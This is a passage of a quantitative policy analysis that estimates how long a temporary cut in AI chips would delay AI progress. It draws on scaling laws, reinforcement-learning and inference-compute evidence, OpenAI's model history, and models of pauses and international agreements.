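The Chinchilla scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much less useful extra compute becomes when text runs out. Suppose this happens just when model size and data are in balance, and developers spend all further compute on larger models. With the exponents from Epoch AI's forecasting model, the first tenfold increase in compute after that point lowers the reducible loss by 24 percent instead of the usual 30, and the second lowers it by only 15 percent. These correspond to w values of 0.8 and 0.45. The calculation assumes developers never repeat text, so it probably understates how useful the extra compute is.

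Models trained repeatedly on the same text start to memorise it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) points out that earlier scaling laws for repeated text did not account for this. With better regularisation (techniques that discourage memorising), the gains from compute became regular again.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest measurements, from small models trained on a fixed set of 100 million tokens. With an earlier recipe, the loss fell to a minimum of 3.35 at about 10^19 FLOP, then rose with more compute. A developer using that recipe with 10^20 FLOP could have lost nine tenths of its compute and still trained an equally good best model.

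Baron and colleagues then adjusted the training settings to the size of each run and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. The loss fell to 3.27 at 10^19 FLOP and to just under 3.20 at 10^20. More compute was lowering the loss again, but only because the methods for using it had improved. Their largest models had about 400 million parameters, and frontier developers use several hundred thousand times as much text, so the exact figures are unlikely to hold at frontier scale.

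A shortage of text therefore shortens the delay, but perhaps not by much. Developers that run short of human-written text can use AI models to generate additional text, which takes compute. A compute cut would then reduce their supply of data as well as the size of their training runs.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training makes it more likely to repeat what worked, is now a large part of post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. New techniques around September 2024 made it worthwhile to use far more compute for post-training, and the article mentions one estimate that this compute is growing tenfold every four months.

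The most detailed public scaling curves come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours to compare training methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that solved mathematical problems. Performance followed an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

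C is RL compute, C_mid is the amount that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours and correctly predicted the results of the next 50,000. B was about 1.7, and the pass rate on problems held out from training flattened near 0.65. An ordinary power law fitted to the same first half predicted an eventual pass rate of 1.0.

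With B at 1.7, the cost of losing nine tenths of the RL compute depends on where the run was on the curve.

| RL compute before the cut | Share of possible gain before | Share after a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × C_mid | nearly 100% | 98% |
| 10 × C_mid | 98% | 50% |
| C_mid | 50% | 2% |

A compute cut loses nearly all of the performance gain in the middle of the curve, but almost none near the top, where the curve is flat. However, the curve applies to only one model and one set of problems. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute, and a fix to the numerical precision of an early version of the method raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer that keeps adding harder problems and better base models may never spend long on the flat part of the curve.

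It is also unclear how far the result extends to frontier models. If the chips ran at 30 percent of their top speed, 100,000 chip-hours would be about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than one-seventieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describe larger systems whose scores kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Microsoft AI trained a model with about a trillion parameters for thousands of steps. Meta also saw steady gains on tasks outside the training set.

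Training steps are a poor proxy for FLOP, though. Microsoft AI raised the maximum answer length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens during training, so later steps probably took much more compute, which would make returns to compute lower than returns to steps. Some runs also collapsed, and Microsoft AI restarted them by training an earlier version of the model on successful answers from the failed run.

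The best public analysis of how RL compute improves OpenAI's models is *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* by the philosopher Toby Ord, who read the gains off OpenAI's charts. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, from about 33 to 66 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. A 10,000-fold increase, spanning o1 and its successor o3, raised the score from 26 to 88 percent. Both results amount to around 16 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

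Ord guesses that a millionfold increase in RL compute is worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, so a tenfold increase in RL would be worth only roughly a doubling of pre-training. While RL was a tiny share of training, these gains required little extra compute. If RL grows from 1 to 10 percent of pre-training compute, the total rises by less than a tenth, but once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that its developer was already using as much compute for RL as for pre-training, and Ord thought in late 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to doing so.

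Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of this but considers the RL data too thin for firm conclusions. Ord's slopes come from a few points on charts that leave out important details, and they reflect the methods of 2024 and early 2025. Khatri and colleagues found that their recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as a common older one.

If Ord's conversion is roughly right, the end of cheap RL growth lengthens the first-day lag. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year, worth one extra order of magnitude on top of the worked case's 1.18. A cut at that time could have spared the small RL runs and removed only one order of magnitude, a lag of between five and six months. Once RL uses half of training compute and grows no faster than the rest, the trend gains about 1.4 orders of magnitude a year and a cut removes 1.3,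 for a lag of about 11 months. (This assumes that pre-training also kept growing fivefold a year, which it probably didn't during the RL boom.)

Recovery could nevertheless become faster, because a developer would still have its old pre-trained model after the cut. Suppose it had been dividing its training compute equally between pre-training and RL. It could keep the old model and spend all its remaining compute on a new RL run a fifth the size of the old one. By Ord's conversion, that loses only about a quarter of an order of magnitude, which better methods could make up in around six months if efficiency grows threefold a year.

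How long a developer could go on like this depends on whether RL creates new abilities or mostly makes existing ones more reliable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train two models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, on mathematical problems. The models usually got better at solving a problem on the first attempt. But given 1,024 attempts, they often solved fewer problems than before RL, which suggests that training had made them drop some approaches that occasionally worked.

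There were exceptions, such as a task called BoxNet, which the larger model had rarely solved. RL on mathematics raised its success rate there from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on the first attempt and from 34 to 51 percent within 1,024 attempts. In a broader comparison, about 13 percent of the larger model's answers after RL used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the original couldn't have found it. Cheng and colleagues also found that scaling curves fitted early in training predicted later results well in some subjects and poorly in others.

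RL may also be easier to run on the chips left after a cut. In a typical run by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of 80 chips generated answers and the other 16 updated the model. Generating answers doesn't require such fast connections between chips, so a developer could use scattered or older chips for it. Consumer machines would be less useful, because frontier models are too large for most of them.

### Computing at the time of use

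A reasoning model can do better on a hard problem if it writes a longer chain of intermediate steps, makes several attempts or runs several agents in parallel. Ord finds that a hundredfold increase in this inference compute raises AIME scores from about 20 to 80 percent, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. That is nearly twice the gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute.

The two kinds of compute also depend on each other. In one comparison by Ord, RL improved a model only a little when its answers stayed the same length. Most of the gain came from allowing answers about 30 times as long. If a chip shortage forced developers to cap answers at their old length, much of the benefit of RL would disappear even though the trained model was unchanged.

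A cut in all chips can therefore delay progress by more than the training figures indicate. Ord cites two estimates that a thousandfold increase in compute at the time of use is worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute. At that rate, a tenfold cut in compute per task would be equivalent to losing two thirds of an order of magnitude of training compute. Together with the tenfold cut in training, the loss is 1.67 orders of magnitude, and the lag at the worked case's pace is 17 months instead of 10. This is probably too long, because compute per task has also been growing, so the two together have grown faster than training compute alone.

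Developers could also avoid this extra loss on some tasks. With a tenth of the chips, they can give every task a tenth of the compute, or run a tenth as many tasks with full compute. A government or an AI company would presumably give its most important work full compute. The best available performance would then fall only as much as the training cut implies, while ordinary customers would lose more. The 10-month figure is more relevant to the risk that a few users do something dangerous with a very capable model.

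The shortage should ease as models get cheaper to run. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, a version of o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to get about 27 percent of FrontierMath right in April 2025, and a version of GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over those eight months.

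If the cost of using AI models kept falling five- to tenfold a year, it would make up for a tenfold shortage of chips in 12 to 17 months. It would probably take longer after a cut, because some of the past savings came from newer chips, which don't help if nobody is allowed to use them, and some came from training small models to imitate new large ones.

### GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's own models look like a test of how much training compute matters, because GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less of it.

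| Model | Release | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5, amount unknown |

GPT-4.5 was an attempt at another tenfold jump. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough compute. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input to GPT-4.5 as for input to GPT-4o, and 10 times as much for output.

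GPT-4.5 seems to have improved on GPT-4 about as much as expected from its extra pre-training compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates the benefit of more pre-training from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, a short enough period for methods to have changed little. GPT-4.5's benchmark scores were at or above the level that the trend across those models predicts for ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute.

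GPT-4.5 still wasn't a commercial success. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and saw this as a disaster. If so, better training methods improved coding more than a tenfold increase in pre-training did.

OpenAI then concentrated on post-training a smaller model. In an illustration by Epoch AI, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would have matched its performance. The tenfold reduction in pre-training spending varies by benchmark and is based on limited data.

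OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because experiments on such a large model are slow and expensive, good RL problems take time to make, and competitors were pressuring it.

GPT-5 isn't good evidence that training compute matters less than the conversion assumes, because it differed from GPT-4.5 in its methods as well as its compute. More efficient algorithms can more than make up for a smaller training run without changing the benefit of extra compute, and the GPT-4.5 result suggests that extra compute still helped.

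A better argument for this reading comes from the industry as a whole. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI, although the very largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year. That is growth of at most 1.6-fold a year for most of the best models. If effective compute still grew 15-fold a year, improved methods must have contributed nearly tenfold growth a year. The first-day lag would still be 10 months, but recovery at an unchanged pace of research would take 12 months instead of 25.

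The other interpretation is that compute mattered as much as ever, but developers used it for something other than final training runs. While OpenAI's final run shrank, its research compute spending was on course to nearly double, and most of its compute was already going to experiments, as Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes. OpenAI probably wouldn't have spent so much more on compute if it thought compute had stopped mattering. It could still have been wrong about the value of the extra experiments, and some of the money may have gone to basic research or unreleased models.

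The second reading fits the evidence better, and it suggests that the 12-month recovery estimate is too optimistic. If experiments produced the tenfold yearly gain in methods, a compute cut would slow that gain too. Researchers' survey answers imply a 2.5-fold slowdown, in which case recovery would take two and a half years.

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that OpenAI was adding chips quickly, and that post-training would soon make up too much of the total compute to keep growing so much faster than the rest. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, but there is no public estimate of its training compute, so outsiders can't check the prediction.

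Evidence from other developers is mixed. In April 2026, Meta said it was developing larger models than Muse Spark. It also claimed, based on tests on small models, that its new pre-training methods could match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1, which has 35 billion active parameters, on about 34 trillion tokens. That took roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP before RL, about a third of GPT-4's training compute, yet Microsoft AI describes the model as competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of benchmarks.

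## The delay left after a temporary cut ends

Buterin's cut would end after one or two years, and the returning chips would undo only some of the losses. A worked example helps show which ones. Before the cut, training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. For 18 months, training runs stay at a tenth of their old size, and methods improve 2.5 times more slowly, as researchers' survey answers imply. Methods then return to their old pace at once. The example is an illustration, not a forecast, especially because the assumed slowdown in methods rests on opinion.

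### From the first day to month 18

The table gives orders of magnitude relative to the eve of the cut. The lag is for models newly trained from scratch.

| Moment | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Uncut trend | Lag behind trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut begins | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 10 months |
| Month 9 | −1 | +0.14 | −0.86 | +0.88 | 18 months |
| Month 18, cut still on | −1 | +0.29 | −0.71 | +1.76 | 25 months |
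| Month 18, chip stock kept growing | +1.05 | +0.29 | +1.33 | +1.76 | 4 months |
| Month 18, chip stock did not grow | 0 | +0.29 | +0.29 | +1.76 | 15 months |

Effective compute grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year without the cut and by only 0.19 during it, so every month of the cut adds about 25 days to the lag. The lag is therefore longest just before the chips return. A model trained from scratch at that point has about a fifth of the effective compute of the best model from before the cut, and matching that model would take almost four more years at the growth rate during the cut.

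The old best model still exists, however, so the best AI available at month 18 is 18 months behind the trend, not 25. Developers can also keep training that model. If a developer could spend all its remaining training compute on its best existing model, and each new method helped as soon as researchers found it, effective compute would rise by nearly 60 percent over the 18 months, a gain that took two months on the old trend. Reinforcement learning (RL) might do better. On Toby Ord's rough conversion, a new RL run on the old pre-trained model could pass the old record after about 15 months, even with slower research.

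### If factories keep making chips

The 25-month lag has three parts. Switching off nine tenths of the original chips adds about 10 months, the missing growth in training compute adds nearly 11, and slower algorithmic progress adds a little over 4. The original chips come back when the cut ends, which removes the 10 months. Whether the 11 months also disappear depends on what happened to chip production during the cut.

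If factories kept making chips and owners kept installing them, training compute jumps to where the trend would have put it. Only the missed algorithmic progress remains:

1.5 × (0.48 − 0.19) = 0.43 orders of magnitude

0.43 / 1.18 = 0.37 years, or about 4 months

If the chip stock did not grow during the cut, developers get back only the compute they had before it. They have also missed 18 months of compute growth, worth 1.05 orders of magnitude. This brings the total loss to 1.48 orders of magnitude and the lasting delay to about 15 months.

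Reality would probably lie between the two. If the chip stock grew 2.2-fold a year during the cut, for instance, the lasting delay would be about 10 months. Companies have little reason to buy chips they can't switch on, but many have signed contracts they can't cancel, and large sites take years to build. Builders might well finish sites already under construction and cancel those planned for later.

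The shortage would then appear after the cut ended. If the chip stock stayed flat for 18 months and then took another year to start growing again, the lasting delay would rise from 15 to 22 months.

### Longer cuts and slower research

For other cases, let T be the length of the cut and s the factor by which it slows algorithmic progress. With c and a as the yearly growth factors of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, the lasting delay is

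T × (1 − 1/s) × log a / (log c + log a)

if the chip stock keeps growing on trend, and

T × [log c + (1 − 1/s) × log a] / (log c + log a)

if it doesn't grow at all. Each cell below gives the delay with a growing stock and then with a frozen one, in months.

| Algorithmic progress during the cut | 12-month cut | 18-month cut | 24-month cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not slowed | 0 / 7 | 0 / 11 | 0 / 14 |
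| 2.5 times slower | 3 / 10 | 4 / 15 | 6 / 20 |
| 5.6 times slower | 4 / 11 | 6 / 17 | 8 / 22 |
| Stopped | 5 / 12 | 7 / 18 | 10 / 24 |

Even if research stops completely, a two-year cut leaves a delay of only 10 months when the chip stock keeps growing. The delay equals the length of the cut only if methods stop improving and the chip stock stops growing.

In both formulas, the depth of the cut affects the lasting delay only through s, because developers get the original chips back whether they lost 90 percent of them or 99. With the surveys' elasticity of 0.4, a 99 percent cut slows research by a factor of 6.3. After an 18-month cut of that depth, the lasting delay is 6 months with a growing stock and 17 months with a frozen one, not much more than after a 90 percent cut.

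How a developer uses its remaining chips has a similar effect. If it spares its final training run and reduces compute for experiments instead, its models are better during the cut, but its methods improve 3.2 times more slowly, and the lasting delay is 5 months instead of 4.

Faster algorithmic progress before the cut narrows the gap between the delays with a growing stock and a frozen one. If efficiency was growing tenfold a year, an 18-month cut leaves a delay of about 6 months with a growing stock, because there is more algorithmic progress to lose. With a frozen stock the delay is 14 months, slightly shorter than when algorithmic progress is slower, because compute accounted for less of the trend before the cut.

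### The first months after the cut

Developers would catch up later than the table shows, because they need time to train new models after the chips return. Suppose a full-size run takes four months, about as long as GPT-4.5's did, and a developer can stop early and release a smaller model. In the growing-stock case, a model released after one month would have a quarter of the normal training compute and still be 10 or 11 months behind the trend. The delay would be 7 or 8 months after two months of training, and would reach its lasting level of a little over 4 months after four.

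Matching the old best model takes much less time. With a growing stock, the developer's chips are together 11 times as fast as before the cut, and its methods are nearly twice as efficient. A training run that once took four months would take less than a week. With a frozen stock, it would take about two months. Post-training and the repairs that any new cluster needs would add to both times.

Because training takes time, the cut also delays some levels of capability more than others. These figures are for models trained from scratch after an 18-month cut.

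| When the uncut trend would reach the level | Delay, growing chip stock | Delay, frozen chip stock |
|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 15 months | 17 months |
| Month 6 | 13 months | 16 months |
| Month 12 | 8 months | 15 months |
| Month 36 | 4 months | 15 months |

With a growing stock, developers reach capability levels just above the old frontier more than a year late, but distant levels only 4 months late. For the delay to shrink this much, they have to make nearly 18 months of progress at the old pace in the 4 months after the cut.

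The signing bodies could soften this jump by signing in one week out of ten, then two, and so on. If they spread the return over a year, progress would run at a little under twice its old pace for about 16 months. The lasting delay would be slightly longer, because research would take longer to get back to full speed.

The leading developers could also have a larger share of the world's chips after the cut than before it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025. Doubling that share would add 0.3 orders of magnitude of compute, or 3 months of the old trend, which would remove most of the lasting delay in the growing-stock case. But OpenAI could have tried to gain that share without a cut, so the larger share shortens the delay only if the cut makes chips easier to get.

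### Ideas waiting for a large test

The calculation treats missed algorithmic progress as permanently lost. But researchers would still have ideas during the cut, and some of those ideas would need larger tests than the remaining compute allowed. When the cut ended, researchers could test all of these ideas at once, and methods might improve faster than before for a while.

The equations in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* imply that a developer would partly catch up after the cut ends. In that model, ideas get harder to find as methods improve, so a developer whose compute is back on trend but whose methods are still behind has easier ideas left to find. With an elasticity of 0.4, algorithmic progress right after the cut ends would be about 1.8 times as fast as the old trend, and total progress would be about 30 percent faster. The remaining delay would shrink from a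 little over 4 months to about 2 within a year. This is a generous estimate of the catch-up, because the model leaves out training time and assumes that researchers can use the extra compute well immediately.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives reasons to expect less. "Overhang" here means how far leading developers could quickly raise capabilities, especially through larger training runs, if rules allowed it. When the cut in the worked example ends, the overhang is a tenfold increase in training compute if the stock was frozen and a hundredfold increase if it grew. The article compares two simple outcomes, in which developers either jump to where they would have been or resume progress at the old rate from where it stopped. The article's author expects the truth to lie between the two but doesn't know where.

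Developers may not fully catch up, partly because they learn from each run how to do the next. A run of 10^28 FLOP should go better if the developer did one of 10^27 the year before. In the growing-stock case, the first full run after the cut would be over a hundred times larger than the developer's latest run and 11 times larger than any it has done. AI progress also speeds up later progress, because better models help with research, earn revenue, and attract investors and staff. All of these effects would be weaker after 18 months without much progress.

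*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* looked for cases in which a technology advanced unusually fast after a restriction and found that they were uncommon. Land speed records partly caught up, but not for long, and few people were working on them. The US Navy between the world wars may be another example, though other great powers' navies showed nothing similar. This is only weak evidence against a large overshoot, because a technology has rarely lost most of a crucial input and then got it all back.

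Even without an overshoot, a developer that had come out of the cut would reach any given level of capability with a different mix of compute and methods than one that never went through it. If the chip stock grew, it would have about 1.8 times as much training compute as on the old trend, and less efficient methods. If the stock was frozen, it would have about a third less compute and more efficient methods.

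That difference could matter if AI systems start to do most of the research. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* assumes this happens at a fixed level of capability. A field that reaches that level with more chips and cruder methods has more easy software gains left, and can run more AI researchers to find them. In one simulation, faster growth of investment beforehand raised the maximum speed of the later takeoff from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. The post argues that a pause in software progress would have a similar effect. But its author set several parameters arbitrarily and treats the figures as illustrations, so the direction of the effect deserves more weight than its size.

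### Repeating the original path late

The scenarios behind the 4-month and 15-month lasting delays in the earlier table differ only in how much compute developers have when they resume. Developers could also have the compute available but use only part of it. The economist Li Gan calculated how small that part would have to be for a pause to delay every later milestone by the pause's full length.

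In Gan's model, one lab takes 18 months at full speed to go from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The lab uses half its compute for research that makes its models more capable. Total compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of the compute research gets. More capable models also speed up research.

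Now the lab pauses this research for a year at the start, while its stock of chips keeps growing. By the end of the year the stock is four times as large, so an eighth of it supplies as much compute as half did before. If the lab resumes with an eighth, its capability and research compute at every stage are what they would have been a year earlier without the pause. Nothing else in the model affects its pace, so it repeats the original path exactly 12 months late. After an 18-month pause, the lab would need only a sixteenth of its stock to repeat the path 18 months late.

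If the lab uses more than that, it catches up. If it goes back to using half its compute for research, it has four times the research compute it originally had at each stage and works twice as fast. Gan (2026) explains in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the lab reaches a milestone when its research capacity, added up over time, reaches a certain total. Research capacity here means the square root of research compute, and it doubles every year. At full speed, the lab finishes when capacity has grown to 2.83 times its starting value. If the lab pauses while capacity grows from 1 to 2, capacity has to reach 3.83 instead, which happens in month 23.

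The lab therefore finishes only 5.2 months late after a 12-month pause, although it reaches the first milestone after the pause 12 months late and the halfway point about 6 months late. By the same formula, an 18-month pause would delay the end by 8.6 months. If the full-speed path took 36 months instead of 18, a 12-month pause would delay the end by only 2 months, because the lost year would be a smaller share of the research needed. The delay from the cut in the worked example also shrinks over time, but to a different limit of about 4 months.

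Gan's pause is milder than Buterin's cut because the chips stay on and the lab can use them for safety research, but it is stricter because the lab does no dedicated capability research. The numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents them as judgments, not estimates. The result about the smaller share doesn't depend on these numbers, since it requires only that compute keeps growing and that capability and research compute determine the pace of research.

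The lasting delay therefore depends heavily on the rules that apply after the cut, because a lab has no reason of its own to resume with an eighth of its chips. In one of Gan's policies, a lab spends the pause on safety research, then repeats the old path while giving the rest of its compute to safety. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent at full speed to 8 percent, even if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as in the main scenario. But customers get nothing for 30 months, and few companies would survive that without public money.

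### One to two years for what?

Buterin wants the cut "to buy more time for humanity to prepare". That could mean time in which nobody has a much stronger model than today's, or more time before AI reaches some later level. A cut of one to two years provides about one to two years of the first kind, plus the time needed to train a new model. It delays distant milestones by 3 to 6 months if the chip stock keeps growing, and by 10 to 20 months if it doesn't. Buterin's scheme switches chips off without stopping anyone from making more, so the delay it would produce by itself is closer to 3 to 6 months.

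The first kind of time is less certain than it looks, because it depends on whether the cut leaves developers a tenth of the old chip stock or a tenth of a growing one. With a growing stock, a new model could match the old best one after 13 or 14 months, and developers could train something stronger in the last four or five months of an 18-month cut.

Time without a stronger model is useful for work on existing systems. Safety researchers could study the most capable models, software companies could fix the flaws those models can exploit, and governments could negotiate while no developer was pulling far ahead. AI Impacts argues that this time is more useful when AI is close to being very dangerous, because researchers then have stronger models to work with and understand the problem better. That supports Buterin's plan to wait for warning signs.

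However, negotiators might have less time than the cut lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause capability research while their chip stocks keep growing. At the start, the lagging country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader's frozen frontier. It would need 8.6 months after a year of the pause and 5.7 after two years, so the leading country has less and less time to notice a violation and respond. Gan assumes that the lagging country always has 12 months to respond. With these response times and the assumed payoffs and monitoring costs, cooperation can hold until month 18.9, barely longer than the cut in the worked example. Freezing the chip stocks would stop chip growth from shortening the catch-up time, and would also lengthen the lasting delay.

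Postponing later milestones matters more for slow projects that must be ready before AI reaches a given level. Buterin's defences include better air filtering and faster vaccine production, which depend on factories and public budgets more than on access to the latest model. If such a project needs an extra year before superintelligence, and superintelligence is three years away, an 18-month cut would be enough if the chip stock were frozen, but falls about 8 months short if the stock keeps growing.

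Very fast progress after the cut ends also hampers preparation. AI Impacts points out that safety researchers would have less time with each new generation of models, and that if we knew catch-up growth would follow a pause, it might be better not to pause yet. Some preparation can be done without delaying milestones. In Gan's main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent while every capability still arrives on its original date.
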